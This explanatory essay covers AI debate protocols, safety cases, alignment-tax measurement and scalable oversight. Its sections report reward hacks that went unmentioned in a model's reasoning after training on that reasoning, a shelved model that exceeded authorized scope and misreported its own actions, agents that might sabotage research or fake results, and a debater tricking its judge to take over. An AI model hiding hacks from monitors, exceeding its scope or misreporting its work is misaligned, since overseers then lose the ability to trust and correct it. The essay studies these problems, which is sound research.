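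For example, suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked how many prime numbers there are below 2^100, which is about 10^30. Alice gives a total and a count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it, and so on. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge needs only some addition and subtraction and one test of whether that number is prime.

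But Alice has to know the correct total, and Bob has to know which half is wrong. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes takes about 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of n bits. Going from n = 100 to n = 200 raises this from roughly 10^15 steps to 10^30, but only doubles the number of rounds. The theorem limits only the judge's computation, not the debaters'. Irving and colleagues presented it as an analogy and didn't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

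*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge's share of the work can be even smaller, measured by how many bits of the debate the judge has to read. If Alice writes down the result of every step of a calculation with 2^30 (about a billion) steps, Bob can name one faulty step in 30 bits, and the judge needs three more bits to check it. For any problem in PSPACE, the number of bits grows only as the logarithm of the question's length. This result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it suggests that the main obstacle is the computing power debaters need to argue honestly, rather than the judge's reading time.

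### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often exploit this limit. They called the problem *obfuscated arguments*. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so the dishonest debater's argument must contain a flaw, but neither can find it.

A simple example is RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large secret primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. A debater who could always tell which would be able to find the smaller factor by halving the search range about 1,024 times, but no publicly known method can find that factor efficiently.

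Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a judge, because the two sides' arguments look so different. They were more worried about physics, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying. The dishonest debater repeatedly picks a plausible subclaim that is likely to be true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After many repetitions, the argument contains enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

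Honest arguments can be just as long. The partial examples had fewer than half of their branches expanded, and some examples already contained about 30 claims. If an argument needs 30 claims and each is 99% certain, with independent errors, the conclusion is only 74% certain. The judge sees a complicated argument in which one side says a flaw is unlikely and the other says there is probably one somewhere. Any step the judge checks will almost certainly be correct, whether or not the argument has a flaw.

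Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, people can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify themselves. In the complexity analogy, this reduces what debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, roughly the problems whose answers have a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The 2018 theorem is still true, but the limit it describes was a poor guide to debaters people could build.

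### Making honesty affordable

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the honest debater's computation as well as the judge's. In its simplest protocol, Alice writes out all T steps of a computation, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The debaters need time proportional to T log T, while the number of human judgments doesn't depend on T. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

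For a computation of a million steps, T log T is about 20 million, which a computer can easily handle. Alice can't hide a flaw, because Bob has enough computing power to repeat every step she wrote down.

That protocol assumes people always give the same answer to the same question. A second version allows judgments to vary. In one example, an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to decide whether a certain study is flawed. Alice says that a person would call it flawed with probability 3/4. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks many people and checks whether the share who call it flawed is close to 3/4.

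The number of human judgments this version needs grows as K², where K measures how sensitive the final answer is to human judgment. If the probability of each judgment shifts by at most 1%, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K%. The number of judgments doesn't depend on T, but it can still be far more than anyone can pay for. With the constants in the published protocol, K = 1 already requires about 20 million judgments to settle one dispute. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, so 99% reliability takes about 130 repetitions and up to 2.6 billion judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of the theorem with different constants in the proof checker Lean. A tighter proof could probably lower the number of judgments a great deal, but the protocol has to measure a probability to within 1/600, which takes around a million samples by standard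 estimates.

The protocol also requires Alice to write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written argument can be too long to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short. If an AI needs a million steps and the human-readable version takes the square of that, Alice has to write a trillion steps. A rival that just gives the answer would need only a millionth as many steps.

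### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to debates that explore only part of an argument. Alice is now the *prover* and Bob the *estimator*, who no longer has to find the flaw. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the claim into q subclaims that together settle it. She also says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
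3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims. These imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice named, she wins the difference on average. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it. At the bottom, a human judgment replaces Bob's new probability.

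Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. One is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His answer implies that the main claim is false, while giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a subclaim and bets that 90% is too low, she wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. Her average gain is zero, so the obfuscation doesn't help her.

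But Bob can say the same thing when all ten subclaims are true. He is then completely wrong about the main claim, yet off by only 10 percentage points on each subclaim. With 1,000 subclaims, he would be off by only 0.1 percentage points on each, and Alice would win almost nothing for being right.

The protocol therefore needs honest arguments to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance e of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × e of being wrong. If all q subclaims have to be true, ρ is q. Suppose instead that we conclude a drug works if most studies find that it does, and two thirds of them do. Bob has to doubt a quarter of the positive studies to overturn the majority, so ρ is only 4, however many studies there are.

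### What the theorem costs

The main theorem has a usefulness half and a safety half. Let d be the depth of the debate.

- **Usefulness.** If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she has a strategy with an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- **Safety.** For any strategy of Alice's, there is an estimator that keeps her average payoff below her share of correct answers divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η. This estimator needs a number of calls to Alice's strategy that grows as q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question.

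It follows that at equilibrium Alice answers correctly more than 1 − 5ε of the time, provided that η is ε/ρ^(d+1) and both of the assumptions about Alice's arguments almost always hold. (The equilibrium is one in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it.)

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but the upper bounds on the number of calls are large. For a 1,000-bit question, d = 5 and ε = 1% guarantee 95% correct answers. If three subclaims are decided by majority and all are true, ρ is 1.5 and the bound is about 5 × 10^13 calls, assuming the unstated constant is 1. With ten subclaims and ρ = 4, the bound is about 4.5 × 10^25. A trained network might need far fewer calls.

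The conditions are also strict. In the second case, each assumption may fail on at most one question in about 410,000, and training must bring both debaters to within 2.4 millionths of their best possible payoffs. If training stopped a thousandth short of equilibrium, the developer would have no guarantee from this theorem, even though the debaters might appear fully trained.

Another gap between the theorem and training is that the proof shows a Bob of limited size exists, but not that training will find him. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which are available only with exponential computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that nobody can run this procedure.

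The safety half doesn't require stability. If Alice has only unstable arguments, Bob can defeat them whether they are true or false, and the protocol in effect gives no answer. A failure of stability therefore makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Developers can detect the failure because Alice's average payoff then stays below a known threshold. But an average over many questions doesn't show which of her answers are wrong, and someone has to respond to the low average by not using her answers.

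An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, when it should have bounded the change in each subclaim's overall probability. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

### Checking sensitivity before the debate continues

The same three researchers worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them. If the sensitivity exceeds a threshold ρ, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person judges the last claim.

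Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her and that a majority decides. If her conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so a paper picked at random from them is wrong about a quarter of the time. If she instead says that only 50 of 99 papers support her, a single error would overturn the result. Bob might have to check all 50, so he objects and wins.

When Alice's main answer is wrong, each level of the debate has at least a 1/ρ chance of passing the error on. With ρ = 4 and d = 5 levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching her. Running about 4,700 debates catches her with 99% probability, and each debate requires one human judgment. Checking every branch would require 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, judgments.

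This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways that matter to a developer. Its guarantee holds for each question rather than on average, and Bob's strategy is an explicit calculation that works against any Alice, so the developer doesn't have to rely on training to find it. Alice still has to be able to solve the subclaims she proposes.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking for it. Even if the judge and an honest Bob work together, being right 90% of the time takes at least 0.8 × ρ^d queries, or about 820 in the example. For an argument in which all 99 parts must be true, ρ is 99 and the bound is close to the number of queries needed to check everything. The stability condition therefore reflects a limit on all such protocols, not just a weakness of one proof. The long chains of reasoning that troubled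 Barnes and Christiano will still take many queries to judge unless someone can restate them in a more stable form or avoid the lower bound's assumption.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the second debater and has a single prover convince the judge. According to Li and colleagues, its results apply when the computation still gives the right answer after a small fraction of the human judgments are corrupted, or when those judgments follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition is a special case of the same low sensitivity, and the second is hard to imagine for human judgment.

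| Protocol | Work for the honest side | Human judgments | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Unlimited | One simple judgment at the end | The problem is in PSPACE |
| Doubly-efficient debate | About T log T steps | Constant, or growing as K² if judgments vary | Someone can write out all T steps |
| Prover-estimator debate | Alice solves subclaims; Bob's bound grows exponentially with q | One per debate; about ρ^d debates before training has a useful signal | A stable argument, for usefulness only |
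| Sensitivity-checked debate | Alice solves subclaims; Bob calculates sensitivity | One per debate; about ρ^d debates | A stable argument, for usefulness only |

### From a theorem to a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The sketch has four main claims:

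1. Training has brought the agent close to the equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small after deployment, because developers keep training the agent on the work it is doing.
4. The setting can tolerate that share of errors.

The first two claims make up the sketch's asymptotic guarantee, where the limit is the equilibrium that training approaches. For the second claim, the sketch relied on prover-estimator debate before the protocol was public. The error in the theorem shows why such a claim needs a checked proof.

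The first claim has the least support. The sketch offers weak evidence that training can find the equilibrium, which is that computers can efficiently solve small games of this type. It also needs an *exploration guarantee*, evidence that the agent isn't avoiding strategies that would earn it a high reward. For example, an agent might avoid a good counterargument, so that training never reinforces it. One proposed test is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. The sketch leaves open how to get a robust guarantee. Reaching a high reward is also not enough if the reward itself is wrong. Li and colleagues note that AI systems often learn to cheat in slightly misconfigured coding environments.

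The judges also have to be reliable. Debate is meant to reach the conclusion people would reach if they examined every branch of the argument, while using fewer resources. If people make the same mistake in many branches, debaters can learn to exploit it.

Experiments have tested only parts of this. In studies cited in the sketch, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but according to the sketch, this benefit had not carried over to cases with little or no such advantage. Most of those studies used one reading-comprehension dataset and shallow debates, so they provide little evidence about whether deep arguments are stable. Li and colleagues also mention large-scale training in mathematics in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. Developers can therefore use something like debate at scale, though mathematical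 proofs are a typical case of arguments in which a single error matters.

### When a few errors are acceptable

The last two claims depend on an idea from Christiano's *low stakes alignment*. A situation is *low-stakes* if a small number of decisions cannot matter much, so developers can notice bad behavior and retrain the system before it does irreversible harm.

Let m be the largest loss that one decision can cause, and let k be the number of decisions the system makes before retraining can take account of them. The goal is for the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned model, to grow no faster than m × k × √T. Like other regret bounds that grow as √T, this one is uninformative until T is large. If m is 1, k is 100 and the constant factor is 1, the bound on the average loss per decision falls to 0.01 only after 100 million decisions. If m is a million, the bound after the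 same number of decisions is 10,000.

Christiano's bound compares the model in use with an aligned model that is competitive with it, so harm and lost usefulness are counted in the same units. But the bound assumes a perfect training objective, and mathematicians have proved bounds of this form for a simple class of learning problems that doesn't include neural networks. Christiano argues that a similar bound should still hold if an aligned model is about as easy to find as an unaligned one, which anyone proposing a competitive method has to show anyway.

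Debate doesn't provide a perfect objective. If it leaves an error rate of ε, the sketch adds a term of m × ε × T to the loss. The average loss then approaches m × ε instead of zero as deployment gets longer.

Errors can also cluster without changing the average error rate. Suppose sabotage takes 50 bad actions, and an agent takes 10,000 actions per project, of which 0.1%, or ten, are bad on average. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of 50 in one project is less than one in 10^18. But an agent that behaves perfectly in four projects out of five and takes 50 bad actions in the fifth has the same average. The sketch assumes that errors could be as harmful as possible, so a developer should assume they cluster this way unless there is evidence against such coordination.

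The proposed deployment is meant to make sabotage harder. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data center with no outside connection, and in that time it might replace one or two weeks of human work. It returns a research paper, and the developers reset the data center. They use the paper only if it passes a series of further debates. Christiano warns that even a low-stakes world could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. According to the sketch itself, resetting the data center may not prevent sabotage spread over many projects.

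These precautions also limit the agent's usefulness. It can't look anything up online or run an experiment outside the data center, its developers must pay for debates about its actions, and it may be unable to answer when it can't find a stable argument. According to the paper, early human-level systems could still do valuable safety research under these conditions, but the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be in low-stakes settings.

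## Measuring safety and usefulness on the same system

The debate safety case needs an error rate, but no theorem gives one for a real language model. None of the other bounds so far covers a large neural network either, so developers have to measure both harm and usefulness. Like two theorems, the two measurements can apply to different systems or settings. For example, a company might test safety on a small research model and usefulness on the product, or test the product's safety with its filters on and its usefulness with them off.

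### Setting up the comparison

A developer needs to compare the model with two others. The first is a version trained from the same starting point on the same budget, but without the safety step. The difference in usefulness between the two is that step's alignment tax. The second is the best rival a buyer could run for the same money. A model can have a tiny alignment tax and still be uncompetitive if the version without the safety step was already less useful than its rivals.

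The safer model and its twin should attempt the same tasks, because this makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose each attempts 1,000 tasks. Both solve 780, the twin alone solves another 40, and the safer model alone solves another 20. The twin therefore scores 82% and the safer model 80%. If the developer compares the results task by task, the margin of error on the two-point difference is about 1.5 points, so the tax is probably real. If each model attempted a separate set of 1,000 tasks, the margin would be 3.4 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

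The set-up around the model also has to stay the same when measuring safety and usefulness. Anzen Research audited Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, in two configurations, and found that the results shifted too much for any single score to guide policy. The host, the reasoning setting and the filter changed together, so the audit can't show which of them affected the results. TechInformed reports that in a government comparison that included K3, testers switched off safeguards that are on in the public versions of the American closed models. That is a sensible way to test what a model can do, but it doesn't measure how safe the public version is.

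It also helps to score harm and usefulness on the same runs, because separate averages don't show how often a system is both safe and useful. Suppose two systems each finish 80% of their tasks and each break a rule in 5% of runs. If the first breaks rules only in runs where it finishes the task, it finishes without breaking a rule in 75% of runs. If the second breaks rules only in runs where it fails the task, the figure is 80%.

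A harder problem is that safety can take far more runs to measure than usefulness. A thousand tasks are enough to estimate a usefulness score to within a few points. But a thousand runs without a violation are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate of 3 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a violation. Developers therefore tend to know much more about a model's usefulness than about its rare failures, and are tempted to estimate the latter by extrapolating.

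### A filter that lowered a hacking score

In October 2026, Moonshot, which makes Kimi, published a rare comparison between two versions of a model. It had found that hacking ability rose steadily as it scaled up the later stages of training, although nobody had set out to teach the model to hack. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed security-related data from two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks. In its internal test, a model receives a program's source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has to exploit the flaw to run code of its choice. The released model solved 81.0% of these tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security-related data left in.

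The 9.5 points measure how well the filter worked on the ability it targeted. That loss is a drawback only for people with a legitimate use for exploits, such as a team testing its own software. Measuring the filter's effect on everyone else would require both versions' scores on ordinary work, but Maier gives both scores only for hacking. Kimi's launch post puts the released model at 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. By Moonshot's figures, then, the released model is competitive at coding, but the filter could have lowered its score by several points or not at all.

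The safety gain was modest. K3, the predecessor, had solved 33.3% of the tasks, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Without the filter, the new model would have gained 57 points over K3, and the filter took back about a sixth of that. The effect looks smaller still in terms of an attacker's effort. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the released model would need four or five attempts to match what its twin did in three. (Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this.)

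The filter looks more effective when Kimi is compared with rival models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, which is below the unfiltered Kimi's score and above the released version's. That ranking applies only to the model as Moonshot released it, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can try to train the missing skills back in.

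### Shortcuts that went unmentioned

Moonshot's filter lowered its target quantity, but in a case from Google, the measured quantity improved while the underlying behavior got worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a run in which the training signal had access to the model's written reasoning. Google looked for *reward hacks*, shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task as intended.

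Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 were silent. By the end there would be 126, and 46 of them would be silent, about four times as many. Openly mentioned hacks would fall only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would see a 61% improvement while hacking increased.

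In a comparable run whose training signal excluded the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the drop. Google's run was small and not part of any production model, so its percentages don't apply to Gemini 4 Argon. Still, developers who want a measure of harm to remain trustworthy should keep it out of training and check the model's actions as well as its words. Baum (2026) argues more generally in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that when the reward depends on an imperfect monitor, further training can make a model better at evading the monitor and therefore less safe.

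### Testing the model that would compete

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the model was due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding product Codex, and to carry out more complex tasks with less human help. *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the scope the user had authorized and the other on reporting its own actions.

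These tests used the same model that would have competed for buyers, with the abilities that made it attractive. A test on a smaller or earlier model could have missed the problem, since the predecessor did better on both evaluations. The model's greater independence also makes both failures more serious, because a person who checks less of its work relies more on it to stay in scope and report honestly.

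OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If it replaced the shelved model, the safety decision delayed buyers by a few weeks. A comparison of benchmark scores would leave out this delay.

Any company that tests one candidate after another runs a growing risk that an unsafe model will pass by luck. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a set of safety tests. If a developer tries ten unsafe models, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A developer who has rejected earlier candidates should therefore test the next one on some new cases. Jackson (2026) argues in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that a private company shouldn't be making the release decision at all when a product is potentially dangerous.

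### Why an early trend may not continue

Testing every candidate at full size is expensive and can happen only after the developer has paid for the training. Developers would like to predict the result from smaller models or earlier stages of training. These predictions can fail when a harmful act requires getting many steps right in a row.

Suppose an exploit takes 20 correct steps, and a model that attempts it gets each step right with the same probability.

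| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps | Expected successes in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.004% | 0.04 |
| 70% | 0.08% | 0.8 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 12 |
| 90% | 12% | 122 |
| 95% | 36% | 358 |

A developer who tested only the two weakest models would probably see at most two successes and might conclude the danger was negligible. Per-step reliability improves smoothly down the table, so it is the better quantity to extrapolate if the developer knows the steps.

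Trends can also change direction. Jason Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, revisited eleven tasks on which larger language models had done worse than smaller ones, adding models trained with five times as much computing power. Performance still fell with size on only four of the tasks. On six it fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout. Extending the original downward trends would have given the wrong prediction for most of the tasks. More recently, Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. These changes were improvements, but a safety trend can also reverse for the worse.

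### Too much optimization against a learned reward

The best-known attempt to find a law for such a reversal is Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train language models against a *reward model*, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer. To measure its errors cheaply, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, optimized answers against these smaller models, and tracked how the gold score changed.

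In the simplest method, *best-of-n*, a language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favorite. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score changes by about

d × (α − βd),

where α and β depend on the size of the small reward model, among other things. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. For reinforcement learning, the formula has ln d in place of the d inside the brackets.

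With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.3, best-of-n gives:

| Answers to choose from, n | Change in gold score |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 |

A developer who stopped at 16 would have seen only improvement. The small reward model's score would not have shown the decline, because it keeps rising past the peak.

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats, and it continued to hold to about 10 nats, or n = 60,000. Extrapolation needs this kind of evidence, a successful prediction outside the range of the fit. The result supports a moderate extension for the same task, training method and family of reward models, but not using the 2022 constants for a current agent or assuming that people's judgment behaves like a gold model.

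Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found that quality still declines under these methods, often before training has gone through the data once.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the outcome of optimizing a reward under a KL penalty depends on how often the reward is wrong by a huge amount. If such errors are common enough, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the original model and being no more useful. If they are rare enough, the optimal model becomes more useful as the KL penalty is relaxed. The reward models tested in the paper seemed to be of the safer kind, but the paper warned that future sources of reward might not be. The average error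 on ordinary answers reveals little about which case applies, because optimization favors extreme answers.

### Overseers weaker than the systems they check

If people use AI systems to check stronger ones, safety depends on the gap in ability between the two. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent. It rates language models in each role with Elo scores, as in chess, and compares these scores with the models' general ability. Skill at a game rose roughly linearly with general ability over a middle range and was flat at both ends, where models were either too weak to play or already as good as the game allowed.

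They also studied *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. With 400 points of general Elo between the first overseer and the final system, the estimated success rates were:

| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

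A chess player rated 400 points below their opponent is expected to score about 9%, and in the last two games the overseer did hardly better than that. The rates fall further as the gap widens.

An invented example shows that extra levels can help, but only up to a point. Suppose the game's rules are worth 400 points to the overseer, so it wins half the time against a system 400 points stronger. If that gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. If the gap grows to 800 points, the best choice is four steps of 200 points, and all four succeed only 33% of the time.

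The study supports rough predictions for similar games and models within the range where the lines are straight. Past that range, a plateau can change the forecast in either direction, because either the overseer or its opponent may stop improving while the other continues. The debate figure also can't be applied to the protocols with proofs, which have different rules and assume debaters near equilibrium. The success rates don't include the computation and delay that each extra level of oversight adds, so a developer would have to measure both on the same chain of models before comparing it with a rival that runs without oversight.

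## Tests for whether the two analyses match

Developers can measure safety and usefulness together only on a system they have built. For more advanced systems, researchers have to rely on theory. Some would rather prove safety first and analyze competitiveness later, which is reasonable for some purposes.

### The case for proving safety first

Cohen and colleagues argue that people need ways to make "future AI" safe, but that nobody can prove anything about a concept that vague. Researchers can check claims about a precisely defined algorithm, even if it is far too slow to run. Cohen and colleagues compare this with minimax, an impractical algorithm that came before AlphaZero and gave people something to approximate.

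Writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the theory of AI safety, defended the study of unbounded agents as a test of understanding. If nobody can write a program that would solve a problem even on an infinitely fast computer, more computing power won't help. They used chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing automaton must hide a person, because no machine could respond to an opponent's unpredictable moves. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could in principle play perfectly by searching every line of play. No real computer could finish that search, but Shannon's explanation showed an understanding of the problem that Poe lacked.

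The same question came up in the discussion under Cohen's 2021 post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which presented the imitator that asks for help. *Inner alignment* is the problem of ensuring that training doesn't select a model with its own goals that predicts well until it has a good opportunity to do harm. Kosoy argued that this problem exists even for a perfect Bayesian, so solving it in that setting contributes a lot to our understanding. She considered the lack of good mathematics for deep learning a separate problem.

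Hubinger at first objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away. He withdrew this once he understood that the Bayesian calculation stood for the training process and not for the finished model, and said he was now much more excited about the work. But he still doubted that developers would ever train a system this way. Exact Bayesian inference is so expensive that, for basically any amount of computing power, they would rather use something more efficient, such as stochastic gradient descent. (This is the standard way to train a neural network, by improving a single model in many small steps.)

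If Hubinger is right, more computing power will never bring developers into the theorem's regime, because they will always have a better use for that power. Kosoy replied that any effective learning algorithm approximates Bayesian inference, in the sense that it learns from a reasonable amount of data. That is plausible for ordinary predictions, but as Hubinger pointed out, it doesn't follow that the algorithm has the Bayesian error bounds, which the safety proof needs.

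### How much rivals matter

Cohen made a more practical case in *The “AI Debate” Debate*, a 2020 post about training AI systems by debate. He worried that a debater might trick the human judge into running code that takes over the world and settles the debate. If people could rule that out, he saw little need to find out in advance whether judges can follow the arguments, because people could try debate and adjust the rules until it worked, or give up.

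Christiano answered that if an AI could easily kill its developers to win a debate, somebody else's AI would probably have killed them for their money already. He wrote that safety apart from competitiveness matters mostly when one project has a very large lead. Cohen thought such a lead was likely, and expected the top one or two teams to be at least a few months ahead of everyone else, maybe more than a year. Christiano expected many people to have very valuable systems long before anyone reached that point. Cohen then lowered his confidence and suggested separate research plans for the two possibilities.

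Rivals would also matter less if they agreed to hold back. In an exchange collected in *All of michaelcohen's Comments + Replies*, Christiano wrote that it would be safest not to build powerful AI for a very long time, but that this was "wildly uncompetitive" and would need strong global coordination. Cohen was more hopeful, noting that rich countries already give up vast economic growth by restricting immigration and housing construction, partly because people fear for their culture.

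Matthew Barnett, another participant, thought the comparison was imperfect. As he understood the economic models, open borders would roughly double world output once, over several decades, whereas advanced AI could make an economy 10 to 10,000 times larger within one decade. A single country that broke the agreement could therefore soon overtake all the others. This is a strong reply if his growth figures are roughly right, but if they are much too high, the temptation to break the agreement is closer to those that countries already resist.

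Christiano's other argument in the debate thread applies even to a project with no rivals. When developers use one AI system to oversee another, the overseer must be able to understand what a treacherous system is doing. If the safe overseer is much less capable than the system it checks, oversight fails inside the laboratory. Methods like debate are therefore safe only if they are competitive, so a safety proof that ignores competitiveness is incomplete. Cohen replied that some designs might give an agent no reason for treachery. BoMAI is an attempt at such a design, so Christiano's argument has less force against it.

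### What a limit result is still good for

In the *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* thread, Christiano called it "certainly reasonable" to work on safety problems without attending to this kind of competitiveness. He never claimed that limit results were worthless, and they have several uses to which his objection does not apply.

A limit result can refute a general claim. Many people expect any sufficiently intelligent agent to seek power, and Cohen and colleagues present their theorem as an exception, which would show that the rule isn't universal even if the agent is impractical to run. A limit result can also help people find mistakes. Cohen noticed the stored-number model and Christiano noticed the precomputed tables because the agent was defined precisely enough for people to look for ways around the argument. Finally, a limit result can suggest parts for a practical system, such as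 short episodes or a rule for when to ask a mentor, as long as somebody then analyzes that system separately.

A safety result that holds in the limit doesn't show that a system with a feasible amount of computing power is safe. In the thread, Cohen sketched a way to close this gap. Suppose an agent considers only world-models that use at most k steps of computation, and treats the best predictions available within that limit as if they were the true probabilities. The same theorems might then hold for this agent, which would become benign much sooner but would also stop improving at a lower level. Safety and usefulness would then both be stated in terms of the same computing limit, k. Cohen called the idea "shady", and the convergence proof doesn't automatically carry over, because the agent's observations come from the world and not from the best k-step model.

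### How cryptographers handled the same gap

Cryptographers also prove security in the limit as keys grow longer, while users judge efficiency at a particular key length. One example is the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, which stretches a short secret into a long stream of random-looking bits. It repeatedly squares a number, keeps the remainder after division by N (the product of two large secret primes), and outputs the last few bits of each remainder.

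*Concrete Security of the Blum-Blum-Shub Pseudorandom Generator* (Sidorenko and Schoenmakers, 2005) recounts that two earlier teams proved the generator can output a number of bits per step proportional to log log N. The proof shows how to turn any program that can distinguish the stream from true randomness into a program that factors N, but it doesn't specify how large N has to be. Users who care about speed want a small N, which makes each squaring faster, and many bits per step, which reduces the number of squarings.

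In the 1990s Mihir Bellare, Phillip Rogaway and other cryptographers began to state such results with explicit numbers, an approach called *concrete security*. A typical theorem has the form "no attacker that runs for at most t steps and makes at most q queries succeeds with probability above ε". Sidorenko and Schoenmakers applied this approach to Blum-Blum-Shub and did the kind of joint calculation Christiano asked for. They show how to choose the size of N and the number of bits per step to reach a desired level of security with the least computation per output bit.

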